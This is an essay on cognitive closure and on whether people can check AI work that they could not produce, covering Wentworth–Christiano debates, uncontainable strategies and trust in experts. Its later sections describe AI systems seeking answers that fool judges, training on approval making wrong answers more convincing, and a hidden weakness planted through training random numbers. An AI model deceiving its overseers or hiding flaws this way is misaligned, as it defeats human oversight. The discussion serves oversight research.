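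Nobody doubts that dogs are closed to prime numbers, but Fodor argued that *any* structured mind must be closed to something. Vlerick objects to inferring that a mind is closed from the fact that it is limited. He describes two creatures that think about places differently. One uses a pair of coordinates. The other divides space into squares, divides the right square into smaller squares, and so on until it finds the spot. Each may be unable to think in the other's way, but both can represent the same places equally precisely. So a mind can be unable to form some representations without being closed to what they represent.

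Vlerick is right that closure does not follow from structure alone. But both of his creatures have a method that works everywhere, and his example gives no reason to think human methods do. He claims only that the existence of limits does not settle whether any truths are closed to us.

### Whether understanding a question is enough

Daniel Dennett and Uriah Kriegel object to the comparison between people and other animals. Rats cannot solve trigonometry problems, but they don't puzzle over them either. People do puzzle over consciousness and free will, and Dennett and Kriegel think anyone who understands a question can understand its answer.

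Dennett's version uses the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's fictional library of every possible book. One of those books must be the best explanation of free will in fewer than five hundred pages of short, grammatical English sentences. Dennett asks why people couldn't understand the book if they can in principle understand all its sentences.

*Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument* (Bevandić, 2017) sets out in detail Kriegel's version, which is about what it takes to understand a question. Someone who understands "What is John's weight?" may not know the answer but must know what would count as one. A person who replied "Yes" would not have understood the question. Kriegel concludes that if people could not even conceive of a solution to the problem of consciousness, they would not fully understand the problem.

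Demircioğlu answered Kriegel in *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism*. He points out that some animals are colour-blind, but not because they fail to understand questions about colour. So one kind of closure has nothing to do with understanding questions, and people might have that kind. He also argues that a child can understand a question about where something is, even if some possible answers involve relativity. This is a good counterexample to Kriegel, because knowing what *kind* of thing would answer a question requires much less than understanding every answer of that kind. McGinn himself can say roughly what a solution to his problem would be like. It would explain how the brain produces consciousness as clearly as biologists explain how the liver produces bile.

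Dennett's version has a weakness, because the best book of a given length in a given language may not be a good one. If explaining free will requires concepts that nobody can introduce in English, the library's best book on the subject will fail to explain it. Dennett's argument works only if there is an explanation that people could read, and defenders of closure doubt that there is one.

Even if Dennett and Kriegel were right, they would have shown only that people can understand the answers to questions they understand. McGinn, in *Interrogative Closure*, suggests that people may also lack the concepts needed to ask some questions.

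Donald Davidson doubted that it makes sense to talk about concepts so foreign to us. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), he argued against the idea of a language that nobody could translate into ours. If some creatures made complicated noises, and no human could ever work out what any of them meant, then on his view we would have no reason to think the noises were a language. To recognise something as speech, we have to connect it with what the speakers believe and with things around them, and by then we have started to translate it. He also thought that we cannot understand what it is for a sentence to be true without the idea of translating it into a language we know.

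This is a strong argument against a wholly untranslatable way of thinking, but closure does not require one. Nagel's nine-year-olds can translate most of what other adults say, such as their talk about weather or breakfast, so they have good evidence that the adults' talk about relativity also means something. Davidson did discuss languages that resist translation only in part, and argued that nobody can sharply separate a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs. He may be right, but the nine-year-olds would still be unable to understand relativity.

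The philosopher Krasimira Filcheva (2017), in *The Ineffable and Its Many Manifestations*, also finds it incoherent to suppose there are truths whose form humans could never represent. But her conclusion is about how to state the idea that some of reality is beyond human expression, which she thinks philosophers should not do in terms of truths or facts.

### Having a theory without finding it intuitive

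Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, accuse McGinn of confusing two conditions. People might be unable to produce a true theory of something. Alternatively, they might have a true theory that they can never find intuitive. Having the theory is a matter of how our representations relate to the world, while finding it intuitive is a matter of how the theory relates to our minds. All four combinations seem possible:

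| Is the true theory available? | Does some theory feel intuitive? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The Earth goes round the sun |
| No | No | Electrons, for a dog |
| No | Yes | An intuitive but false theory of something people are closed to |
| Yes | No | Quantum mechanics, perhaps |

Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy shows that a false theory can feel intuitive, but its believers were capable of understanding the true one.

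Quantum mechanics is the test case because physicists can predict the behaviour of particles extremely accurately with a theory that defies common sense. Suppose that a particle can reach a detector by either of two routes. With only one route open, it arrives a quarter of the time, whichever route that is. We would expect it to arrive more often with both routes open, or at least no less often. But in quantum mechanics each route has an *amplitude*, a number that can be negative. (Amplitudes can also be complex numbers, but this example does not need them.) To get the probability, we add the amplitudes of the open routes and then square the result. If the amplitudes are ½ and −½, the probabilities are:

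- one route open: (½)² = ¼, or (−½)² = ¼
- both routes open: (½ − ½)² = 0

So the particle never arrives when both routes are open. Physicists can set this up with mirrors and single particles of light, and the calculation correctly predicts the result. Anyone who can square a fraction can follow the calculation, but it is very hard to imagine what the particle is doing. The physicist Richard Feynman said he could safely say that "nobody understands quantum mechanics".

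In *The end of science?* (2020), Boudry, Vlerick and Edis ask whether McGinn and Chomsky would say that people are closed to the quantum world. If so, people can be closed to something and still have an excellent scientific theory of it, which makes closure much less of a limit than it sounded. If not, people's bewilderment about consciousness is only weak evidence that they are closed to its explanation, since quantum mechanics bewilders them too.

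This is a good reply to anyone who argues from bewilderment alone. But in his 1989 paper McGinn also argued that neither introspection nor perception could lead people to the property he was looking for. Physicists also have equations for the quantum world, while nobody has anything comparable for the link between brain and experience.

The distinction between having a theory and finding it intuitive also leaves out the case of understanding a theory without finding it intuitive. A student who applies the rule for amplitudes without knowing why it involves squaring has a true theory and can derive correct predictions from it. An experienced physicist may find the result just as strange but know much more about why it holds. Boudry and colleagues themselves note that a beginner has to trust the mathematics and calculate even trivial results, while an expert can often tell that a conclusion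 is wrong before finding the mistake.

Intuition can also change. Boudry and colleagues quote Robert McCauley's remark that people once found it just as hard to believe that the Earth moves, that invisible organisms can kill, or that solid objects are mostly empty space. Physicists often use a familiar idea to understand a new one. Newton explained how a planet can keep circling the sun by imagining a cannon fired from a mountaintop, and Ernest Rutherford later explained the atom by comparing it to the planets. His comparison is misleading in important ways, but students still learn it first and then learn where it fails.

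### Adding tools and other people

McGinn once compared the limits of the mind with those of the body, giving the example that people cannot fly. Vlerick answers that people do fly, in aeroplanes. Similarly, a ten-year-old with pencil and paper can solve problems that nobody could solve in their head.

Boudry and colleagues describe several kinds of aid. Instruments turn ultraviolet light and ultrasound into something people can see or hear. Writing stores more than anyone can remember, and mathematics lets people reason about things they cannot picture. Other people can also help. A colour-blind man can pick out red things by asking his wife, as Vlerick notes, and the scientists who found the Higgs boson together knew things that probably none of them knew alone.

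People can combine these aids in any number of ways, and use them to invent more. Boudry and colleagues therefore think that defenders of closure face a very large task. To show that people will never understand consciousness, they must rule out every possible combination of aids, including aids that nobody has invented yet. Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have concluded that creatures whose brains evolved among slow, medium-sized objects would never understand curved space-time. They would have been wrong, although human biology has hardly changed since.

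If human knowledge has a limit, Boudry and colleagues expect each advance to take more effort than the last, but they expect no point at which progress has to stop.

Nobody has shown that any particular truth is out of reach of every aid. But the success of past aids is not evidence that no truths are closed to human minds. People notice the barriers they overcome, but if there is a property that nobody can form a concept of, nobody will record the failure.

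It is also unclear what people achieve when they pool their knowledge. Suppose one scientist understands the first half of an explanation, another understands the second half, and each takes the other's half on trust. Together they may be able to state and use the conclusion, but neither grasps why it is true. Nobody does, unless a group can grasp something that none of its members do. Boudry and colleagues think a group can, and follow Dennett in regarding the opposite view as a prejudice. Anyone who disagrees can still accept that science works, but will count fewer of its results as understood by anyone.

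### The claim that people can explain anything

The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that people can understand anything that anyone can explain. His argument relies on the theory of computation. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given the right program and enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that it could therefore simulate any physical system, including the brain of a much cleverer alien. The alien's thinking would then be a program that people could run too. The alien might be faster or have a better memory, but people can make up for that with computers and notebooks. Deutsch thinks that believing in any deeper barrier amounts to believing in the supernatural.

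Boudry and colleagues more cautiously suggest that other animals may have fixed limits, like an adding machine, while human thought can be extended indefinitely, like the work of a universal computer.

The weak point in Deutsch's argument is the step from running a program to understanding what it does. A person with enough time and paper could carry out every step of a chess program without learning that it was about chess. Someone could likewise work through a simulation of the alien's brain as the alien understood something, and not understand it themselves. Deutsch's argument therefore requires people to be universal explainers as well as universal computers. He thinks they are, because they can create new explanations by guessing and criticising their guesses, and he sees no reason this process should have a limit. That may be true, but the theory of computation does not prove it.

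There is also the matter of time and memory. According to Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, general computation can need unlimited amounts of both, but a brain has a fixed number of neurons, and an adult can hold only about five to seven items in working memory. Someone who reads 250 words a minute, for eight hours a day, every day for 60 years, will read

250 × 60 × 8 × 365 × 60 ≈ 2.6 billion words.

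The shortest explanation of some fact could be too long for anyone to read even once, let alone keep in mind. Wolfram thinks that, in general, the only way to find out what many systems will do is to follow them step by step.

Some provable statements certainly have no short proof. Kurt Gödel showed how to write sentences of arithmetic that refer to their own proofs, and his method gives us sentences like this one:

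*This sentence has no proof in the system with fewer than a trillion symbols.*

Here "the system" is a fixed set of axioms and rules, and we assume it proves only true statements. If the sentence had a proof with fewer than a trillion symbols, it would be false, and the system would have proved a falsehood. So the sentence is true. The system can also prove it, by checking that no string of fewer than a trillion symbols is a proof of the sentence. But since the sentence is true, every proof of it in the system has at least a trillion symbols, which would take about sixty lifetimes to read.

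Yet the previous paragraph briefly explains why the sentence is true. It can be brief because it uses an assumption from outside the system, namely that the system proves only true statements. This supports Deutsch up to a point, since a new idea can replace an explanation that nobody could read with one that fits in a paragraph. But we can add the new assumption to the system and write a similar sentence about the larger system, and we will then need another new idea. Nothing guarantees that such an idea will always exist or that people will find it.

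### Whether language and mathematics are too narrow

Wolpert doubts that aids like writing and mathematics can remove the limits of human minds, because people created them with those same limited minds. Every proof that people have written is a finite series of statements, each a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. Human language has the same form. Wolpert asks whether it is just luck that a form suited to everyday conversation also suits the deepest facts about the universe. He thinks it at least as likely that people notice only the parts of reality that fit this form.

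One answer is that a finite sentence can describe something infinite. "Every whole number has a successor" is about infinitely many numbers. Wolpert himself mentions that logicians have studied systems with infinitely long sentences, and they did so in books of ordinary length. Vlerick's example of two creatures also shows that the form of a description need not limit what it can describe.

But finite strings do have a limit. We can put all of them in a list, starting with those of one symbol, then two, and so on. Georg Cantor proved that no list contains all the real numbers, which are the numbers we can write as endless decimals. So in any one language there are real numbers that no string describes. People can know that such numbers exist and prove things about all of them at once, but they cannot use that language to say anything about a particular one. This limit applies to every mind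 that thinks in finite strings, not only to human minds. It gives us no reason to believe that an important truth of physics depends on one of these numbers.

Wolpert's last worry is that understanding reality may require something that is as basic as questions and answers but that people cannot conceive of. A paramecium, a single-celled creature, has no idea what a question is, so it cannot wonder what it is missing, and people may be in a similar position. Dennett and Kriegel cannot reply that people would understand the answer, because in this case people would not understand the question. But Wolpert cannot give an example, and it is hard to see what would count as evidence for or against his suggestion. He also admits that his essay, which consists of finite strings, may leave out something important if he is right.

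### Aids that work in ways nobody can follow

The most powerful aids to human thought, unlike pencils and telescopes, can work in ways that their users cannot fully follow. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person who does not know all the steps that bear on whether its result is justified. In "The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods" (2009), he calls it *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all those steps. His main example is computer simulation. A person checking one step per second without stopping for 80 years would check about 2.5 billion steps, roughly as many as an ordinary processor performs in a second.

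An aid can be reliable even if people cannot see how it works. People can test a pocket calculator on sums they have done by hand, and they can check a telescope by looking at a distant tower and then walking over to it. Meteorologists can compare a forecast with the next day's weather even if nobody has followed the calculation, because they know what rain is and can recognise it without the computer's help.

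This affects what counts as overcoming a limit. Suppose a machine produced a theory of consciousness that made excellent predictions, but nobody could follow how the machine had arrived at it or why it worked. By the standard of Boudry and colleagues, people would have access to the truth about consciousness, because they would have an accurate representation of it. By McGinn's definition, they could still be closed to it, because they would not understand why the theory was true, even if they could state it and derive predictions from it with the machine's help. They could check the theory only where its predictions concerned something they could observe or work out for themselves.

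## Whether checking an answer is easier than producing it

Someone who has forgotten the code of a three-digit lock may need up to 1,000 tries to find it, but only one try to check a code that a friend suggests. Many AI researchers hope that overseeing AI will be like this. If checking an answer is much easier than producing it, people can supervise systems that are more capable than they are, even on work they couldn't do themselves.

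### Answers with short proofs

Suppose we want two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8633. If someone suggests 89 and 97, we can check with one multiplication:

89 × 97 = 8900 − 267 = 8633.

If nobody suggests a factor of 8633, we can look for one by dividing by each prime in turn. The first 23 primes, from 2 to 83, all leave a remainder. The 24th, 89, divides it exactly.

The difference grows quickly as the numbers get longer. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two primes of 1,000 digits each and asking someone to recover them from the product. A computer can check the right answer in a split second. Finding it by dividing by each prime in turn would take at least 10⁹⁹⁵ divisions, and even the best known methods, though much faster, would take impractically long on an ordinary computer. Much of the encryption on the internet depends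 on this difficulty.

Computer scientists usually study yes-or-no questions, such as "Does 8633 have a factor between 2 and 90?" The number 89 is a short proof that the answer is yes. *NP* is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here, "short" and "quickly" mean that the proof's length and the number of steps needed to check it grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length *n*, such as *n*³. *P* is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly without being given a proof. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer can check a "yes" by solving the problem itself. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would mean that some answers are quick to check but not quick to find.

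A checker that can judge partial answers helps even more. If the lock clicked whenever the next digit was right, 30 tries would be enough instead of 1,000. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) similarly shows that some writing tasks are intractable for a language model alone but become tractable with a checker that can tell whether the beginning of a text could still be completed acceptably.

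*Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, also shows that, in a precise sense, discovering true statements about what a program does is harder than checking statements that someone else supplies.

But NP contains only problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), pointed out in 2022 that the argument from NP therefore shows only that checking is easier than producing among problems where checking is easy.

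### Claims with no known short proof

Suppose 100 wedding guests have to sit at three large tables, and the couple has a list of pairs who must not share a table. If the wedding planner produces a seating plan, anyone can check it by going down the list. If the planner says no plan is possible, it is much less clear how to check. Sometimes there is a short reason, such as four guests who all refuse to sit with one another. But often nobody can find one, and there are 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) ways to assign the guests to tables. Computer scientists know of no kind of short proof that works for every case where no plan exists, and most believe there isn't one.

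Claims about the best move in chess are also hard to check. Suppose a strong player says a certain move forces checkmate within ten moves. To confirm this, we need a good answer to every reply the opponent could make, then to every reply after that, and so on until mate. With about 30 legal replies each time, there are 30⁹ lines of play, or about 20 trillion. To confirm that the move is the best one, we would also have to compare it with all the others. Winning the game doesn't prove it was best, since a worse move might have won too.

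These limits apply to someone who can only read a proof. A weak verifier who can also question the prover can check many more claims, using what computer scientists call interactive proofs.

Wentworth's example is writing a program that halts, meaning that it finishes instead of running forever. This is easy, since the program can just print "hello" and stop. But checking whether a program halts is impossible in general, because Alan Turing proved that no single method can do it for every possible program.

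Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 paper on training AI with human preferences, replied that the person who asked for the program can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt. Similarly, someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is 6.000001 inches tall can ask for a taller one. A judge only needs to be able to check the answers they accept, not every possible answer.

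This reply works well when some easily checked answers are also good enough. It works less well when the judge can be wrong about what is obvious. Wentworth's main worry was a producer who is trying to deceive the judge and therefore looks for answers that seem fine but are not.

### Research, products and jobs

Most of the work people want from AI systems is not a formal problem. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) argues that evaluation is easier than generation in many areas of ordinary life. Sports fans can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build. Employers spend much less time assessing work than employees spend doing it, and if their assessments were uninformative, promotions and firings would be essentially random.

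Leike's most important example was academic research, because OpenAI, where he then worked, planned to have AI systems do much of the research on alignment while people evaluated it. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large AI conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. When the conference had two committees review the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Leike puts their agreement on accepting the most highly rated papers at 94%.

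Much of the 77% agreement could arise by chance. The conference accepts about a quarter of papers, so two committees that each picked a quarter at random would agree on 62.5% of them (¼ × ¼ + ¾ × ¾). If the real committees each accepted a quarter and disagreed on 23%, each rejected nearly half of the papers that the other accepted. The reviews therefore contain real information, but also a lot of noise. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, since reviewers may share the same blind spots.

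Leike also argues that if evaluating alignment research is no easier than doing it, a human researcher who solved alignment could not convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to solve it again. That would be very bad, but it is not a reason to think that evaluation is easy.

Christiano made an even broader claim in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubted that people could verify important research done by AI systems. Christiano wrote that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". When a reader asked for examples, he said that even a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea, and that it is much easier to confirm that general relativity explains the observations than to invent the theory. He also mentioned computer chips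 and software, and he attached conditions to several of his examples. For instance, the person judging a program should be able to use it and should get a clear explanation and good tests.

Leike himself listed exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether some encrypted data is a picture of a dog is very hard. And if a program might be dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw someone has hidden in it.

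Wentworth and Christiano disagreed most about hidden flaws. Wentworth thought that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. He wrote that almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review if missing a problem meant a death sentence. Christiano answered that nobody would be competent to write papers either if including an error carried the same penalty.

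Christiano accepted that it can be extremely hard to find a security flaw in a program, because an attacker can hide it in one place while the defender has to search everywhere. But when somebody points to a real flaw, others can usually confirm it quickly, so people could use AI systems to look for flaws in the work of other AI systems. Mistakes in mathematical proofs can also be hard to find but easy to confirm. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, but they could see the mistake once Percy Heawood pointed it out.

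The claim that a piece of work has a flaw is therefore like a "yes" answer to an NP problem, and the claim that it has no flaws is like the planner's claim that no seating plan exists. A judge who gets a list of flaws can confirm each one and have it fixed, but still won't know whether the list was complete.

Wentworth also doubted that people would know whether there were flaws too hard to recognise even after someone points them out. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to recognise. In entries from a contest where programmers hide harmful behaviour in innocent-looking code, he found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly after an explanation. This is useful evidence because the organisers know that every entry contains a trick. But human programmers wrote those tricks, and a more able system might write better ones.

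### The air conditioner with one hose

Wentworth's best-known example of a flaw that people miss is a portable air conditioner, which he described in *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (2022). It was the top-rated new air conditioner on Amazon, with 4.7 stars out of 5. It takes in air from the room, cools some of it, and uses the rest to carry heat out of the window through a hose. On a hot day, hot outdoor air then leaks into the house to replace the air that left. A model with a second hose avoids most of this by using outdoor air to carry the heat away. None of the customer reviews he saw mentioned the problem, and he concluded that markets don't fix problems that customers don't notice.

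Christiano replied that a single hose wastes only about 25–30% of the cooling, and that many buyers might reasonably accept this for convenience. Wentworth didn't trust the official energy ratings behind such estimates. In *Preregistration* (2022), he explained that these ratings give 80% of their weight to test conditions in which outdoor air is only 3°F warmer than indoor air. He predicted that adding a second hose to his own air conditioner would increase the difference between outdoor and indoor temperature by at least 50%, and he built one out of cardboard to test this.

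According to *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022), the second hose increased the temperature difference between the room and the air outside by only 10% with the fan on low and 19% with the fan on high. But the room was 13°F cooler than the air outside even with the machine off, so the air conditioner did not cause most of the difference. Measured against the temperature of the room with the machine off, the air conditioner cooled the room by 2.6°F with one hose and 5.1°F with two. Wentworth thought this was the better comparison, but told readers to be suspicious of it because he had chosen it after seeing the results. Christiano later raised his estimate of the loss from using one hose to 35–40%, to allow for humidity, which is fairly close to the loss of about 50% that Wentworth's figures imply.

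Buyers could easily check that the machine cooled them, but not whether a different design would have cooled them much better for perhaps $20 more, because they didn't have the other machine to compare. The second check is more like verifying that a chess move is the best one than verifying that it won the game. Two capable people needed a long argument and an experiment to reach roughly the same answer about one household appliance.

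Two years later, Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, extended the point to most of the things in his house. Someone can use a desk and chair for years without noticing that they are causing neck pain. Others replied that they could tell a water bottle was watertight or a chair was comfortable without being able to make either. The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that Christiano had claimed that checking is *easier* than producing, not that it is *easy*. A hidden defect in a refrigerator counts against Christiano's claim only if making a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing the defect.

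Shah is right about what the claim says, but an overseer who accepts bad work has a problem even if doing the work would have been harder than checking it. Wentworth made a similar point in the same discussion: if people's survival depends on a property of a system that they can't check, being able to check all the others doesn't help.

Leike's and Christiano's examples are mostly tasks in which success is visible, as in sports, or in which the judge can try the product or repeat the experiment. They support the claim that checking is easier than producing for such tasks, particularly when the producer is trying to do them well. Wentworth's examples are mostly about whether something has serious flaws or is worse than the alternatives. They show that a judge can often miss these problems, especially if the effects are slow or have several possible causes.

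The same job can include tasks that are easier to check than to do and tasks that are not. A programmer replying to Wentworth in 2024 said that when a colleague takes over halfway through a task and writes the next step, it is hard to judge whether that step is any good. A finished feature is usually much quicker to review than to build, but it may take a few months of customer use to show whether it was the right feature to build.

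Training can also make work harder to judge. In a discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, another proposal for using AI systems to do alignment research, a critic objected that selecting the ideas that look most promising to human reviewers also selects ideas that fool them. In a similar result, Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval made wrong answers more convincing. Leike accepts that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work, but thinks it might still be easier to evaluate than to produce.

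### Plans that rest on unknown facts

In the cases so far, the judge could recognise a good answer or a flaw once somebody explained it. Yudkowsky worries that people might not recognise a good plan even if they saw every detail. His *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if people can't hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. On the board, a strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice, who can't imagine everything it might do. But the novice can still rule out some actions, such as the program reaching out and knocking over the pieces.

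In *strong* cognitive uncontainability, the agent also knows facts that people don't, and can use them to make plans that people would not expect to work. The article *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of someone from the tenth century who wonders how people in the twentieth century cool their houses. They might suggest building somewhere colder, or diverting a stream through the living room. They would not think of an air conditioner, and even with the exact blueprint, they would have no reason to think the machine would cool anything, because they don't know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure, or that electricity can drive a motor.

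This is different from cognitive closure, because people in the tenth century had the same kind of brain as people today and could have learned these things. Closure would apply only to another kind of plan that the article raises as a possibility, one that nobody could explain to humans even after they had seen it work, much as nobody can explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee.

A judge from the tenth century could still check the air conditioner by switching it on and standing in front of it. People can test any plan this way if it is safe to try first, but not a plan that could do great harm the first time anyone uses it.

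The judge could also learn the missing facts. Someone could give them a tube with a tight piston, let them feel that air gets hot when they compress it quickly, and then teach them the rest a step at a time. But this could take years, and the teacher would decide what to teach. A dishonest teacher could include a false claim that the judge couldn't test.

Leike gives a modern example. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training an AI model can give the model a hidden weakness. A reviewer who doesn't know this could read malicious training code carefully and still approve it. The fact is easy to state, and a reviewer who has learned it knows where to look. The danger is greatest when only the AI system knows the fact.

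The likelihood of a surprising strategy depends on the subject. Noughts and crosses has none, and chemists know enough to be sure that no ordinary chemical reaction turns lead into gold. Human psychology is much less well understood, so it is harder to rule out surprising ways of influencing people. The article also argues that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the technology of the twentieth, and that it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know all the laws that matter.

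### Weak performers as judges

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Kruger and Dunning argued that the skills people need to do something well are often the same ones they need to recognise when it has been done well. If so, checking is no easier than producing for the people who most need help. Their third study tested this with grammar.

In the first part, 84 students at Cornell University took a test of 20 questions. Each question showed a sentence with one part underlined, and students decided whether that part was correct or which of four rewordings should replace it. They also estimated their own scores and how they ranked among their fellow students. Four to six weeks later, 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter came back. Each received five other students' tests, which covered the whole group's range of scores, and judged how many answers on each test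 were right.

The grades the top students gave had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the bottom students. The top students' grades were off by about 1.8 questions per test, and the bottom students' by about 3.5. Everyone then looked at their own test again and re-estimated what percentage of students they had beaten.

| | Estimate before grading | Estimate after grading | True figure |
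|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 61% | 65% | 10% |
| Top quarter | 70% | 80% | 89% |

The top students raised their estimates after seeing how other people had done. The bottom students did not lower theirs, even though most of the answers they had seen were better than their own. Their estimates rose slightly, but the rise could easily be due to chance.

The claim that weak performers greatly overestimate themselves, known as the Dunning–Kruger effect, has drawn statistical criticism. An article published by both Fortune (2023) and Scientific American argues that comparing people's ranks instead of their scores greatly exaggerates the effect. Students in the bottom quarter beat only 12.5% of the others on average, but in Kruger and Dunning's data they thought they had beaten 62%, an error of 49.5 percentage points. The highest scorers thought they had beaten 68%.

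A similar pattern would appear if nobody had any idea of their own rank. Suppose that every student guesses that they beat 65% of the others. The bottom quarter then overestimates by 52.5 points on average, and the top quarter, which beat 87.5% on average, underestimates by 22.5. Kruger and Dunning answered a version of this objection by arguing that if it explained their results, the top students' errors should have been as large as the bottom students'. But that is true only if the average guess is 50%, and most people think they are better than average.

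The grammar test also supports the criticism, because students knew something about how well they had done but very little about how well everyone else had. The bottom students thought they had answered 12.9 questions correctly when they had answered 9.2. They were off by less than a fifth of the test, but their estimates of their rank were off by about 50 points. Across all 84 students, estimates of the number of correct answers correlated with the truth at 0.54, while estimates of rank correlated at only 0.19.

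This criticism is about how people rate themselves, so it doesn't explain why the bottom students were worse at grading other people's tests. That result comes from only 36 people, but it matters more for oversight. It applies most directly to tasks where checking an answer requires working it out yourself. The graders saw only which option each student had chosen, so they had to solve each question themselves, and someone who had got it wrong on their own test would probably mark it wrongly too. If the students had quoted the rule behind each answer, a weak grader could have looked up the rule in a grammar book.

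## Trusting an expert whose reasoning one cannot follow

Most people who look up a rule in a grammar book take the author's word for it. They judge the source instead of the argument, as patients do when they follow a doctor's advice. An overseer who cannot follow an AI system's reasoning might likewise judge whether the system is trustworthy.

### Relying on other people's evidence

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, noticed that he had no evidence of his own for a huge number of his beliefs, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He doubted he could do it at all for relativity, because he had struggled with first-year calculus.

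Hardwig argues that it can be rational to believe an expert whose reasoning one cannot follow. Suppose an expert has good evidence for a claim. A layperson has none, but has good reasons to believe that the expert does. Then the layperson has a good reason to believe the claim, even if they could not understand the evidence. If we deny this, Hardwig thinks, we have to say that people's beliefs become less rational as their society learns more.

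Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team then measured 300,000 events to find the 47 it was looking for. One author told Hardwig that no single university or national laboratory could have done the experiment, and that many of the 99 would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. If knowing something requires having the evidence for it, none of them knows the result. Hardwig argues that either a person can know something without having the evidence, and perhaps without fully understanding it, or only the group knows it.

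The objection that this is faith and not knowledge applies only to trust without good reasons, which Hardwig's argument requires. Someone who believes every stranger in a white coat does have only faith. Hardwig later called trust in experts at least partly blind. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replies that calling it blind makes it sound as if nobody could be justified in trusting an expert, when a layperson can often find out a good deal about how reliable an expert is. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, also argues that trust can be a basis for knowledge.

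Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for yourself. A layperson can raise objections, but only experts can tell whether the objections are any good. He does allow a layperson to refuse to defer if the expert seems to be lying, biased or covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter less between experts, who can test one another's arguments and will catch a colleague who argues in bad faith. But if an adviser is far more able than every human, then every human is a layperson, and none can catch the adviser's bad faith by testing its arguments.

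### Two experts who disagree

Goldman asks what a layperson can do when two supposed experts contradict each other. He divides what experts say into *exoteric* claims, which the layperson can verify, and *esoteric* claims, which they cannot. Some esoteric claims use terms that the layperson does not understand. Others are perfectly clear, but the layperson has no way of telling whether they are true. Since most of an expert's argument usually consists of esoteric claims, Goldman looks for other evidence as well, and lists five possible sources:

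- the arguments that the two experts give, and how each deals with the other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the two experts by third parties, including their qualifications
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

A layperson who cannot judge two experts' arguments may still learn something from how they respond to each other. If one expert has an answer to every point and the other never does, Goldman takes this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first knows more. He puts much less weight on quick and smooth answers, because a well-coached witness can give those too. Even the first sign would be unreliable with an adviser far more able than any human, because such an adviser could probably answer every human objection whether it was right or wrong. A second adviser of equal ability might raise objections that the first could not answer,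 and debate is based on this hope.

People also judge an adviser by whether its advice changes. In experiments by Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026), participants took consistent advice as a sign of bias and revised advice as a sign of ignorance, so an honest expert could lose their trust either way. They were much more willing to follow an algorithm, which would help both reliable and unreliable AI advisers. Participants with their own information used it to filter out incorrect advice, which someone who has to take everything on trust cannot do.

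### When agreement adds nothing

Whether we should trust the side with more experts depends on why those experts agree. Goldman shows this with Bayes's rule, a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change our confidence.

Suppose we think a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an adviser who is right 90% of the time tells us it is true. The adviser endorses true claims nine times as often as false ones, so the odds that the claim is true rise from 1:1 to 9:1, or 90%. Now a second adviser agrees. We multiply the odds by

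P(second agrees, if the first is right) ÷ P(second agrees, if the first is wrong).

If the second adviser is also right 90% of the time, and the two make their mistakes independently, the second is nine times as likely to agree when the first is right as when the first is wrong (0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9). Agreement then raises the odds that the first is right from 9:1 to 81:1, or about 98.8%. But if the second adviser is a disciple who believes whatever the first one says, agreement is certain in both cases, and the odds stay at 9:1, even with a thousand such disciples. Someone who agrees with the first adviser 80% of the time, whether the first adviser is right or wrong, also adds nothing.

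Two AI models trained on similar data probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose the second model agrees with the first 95% of the time when the first is right, and repeats the first one's mistake 60% of the time when it is wrong. Then the second model's agreement multiplies the odds that the first is right by about 1.6, which raises the probability from 90% to only about 93%.

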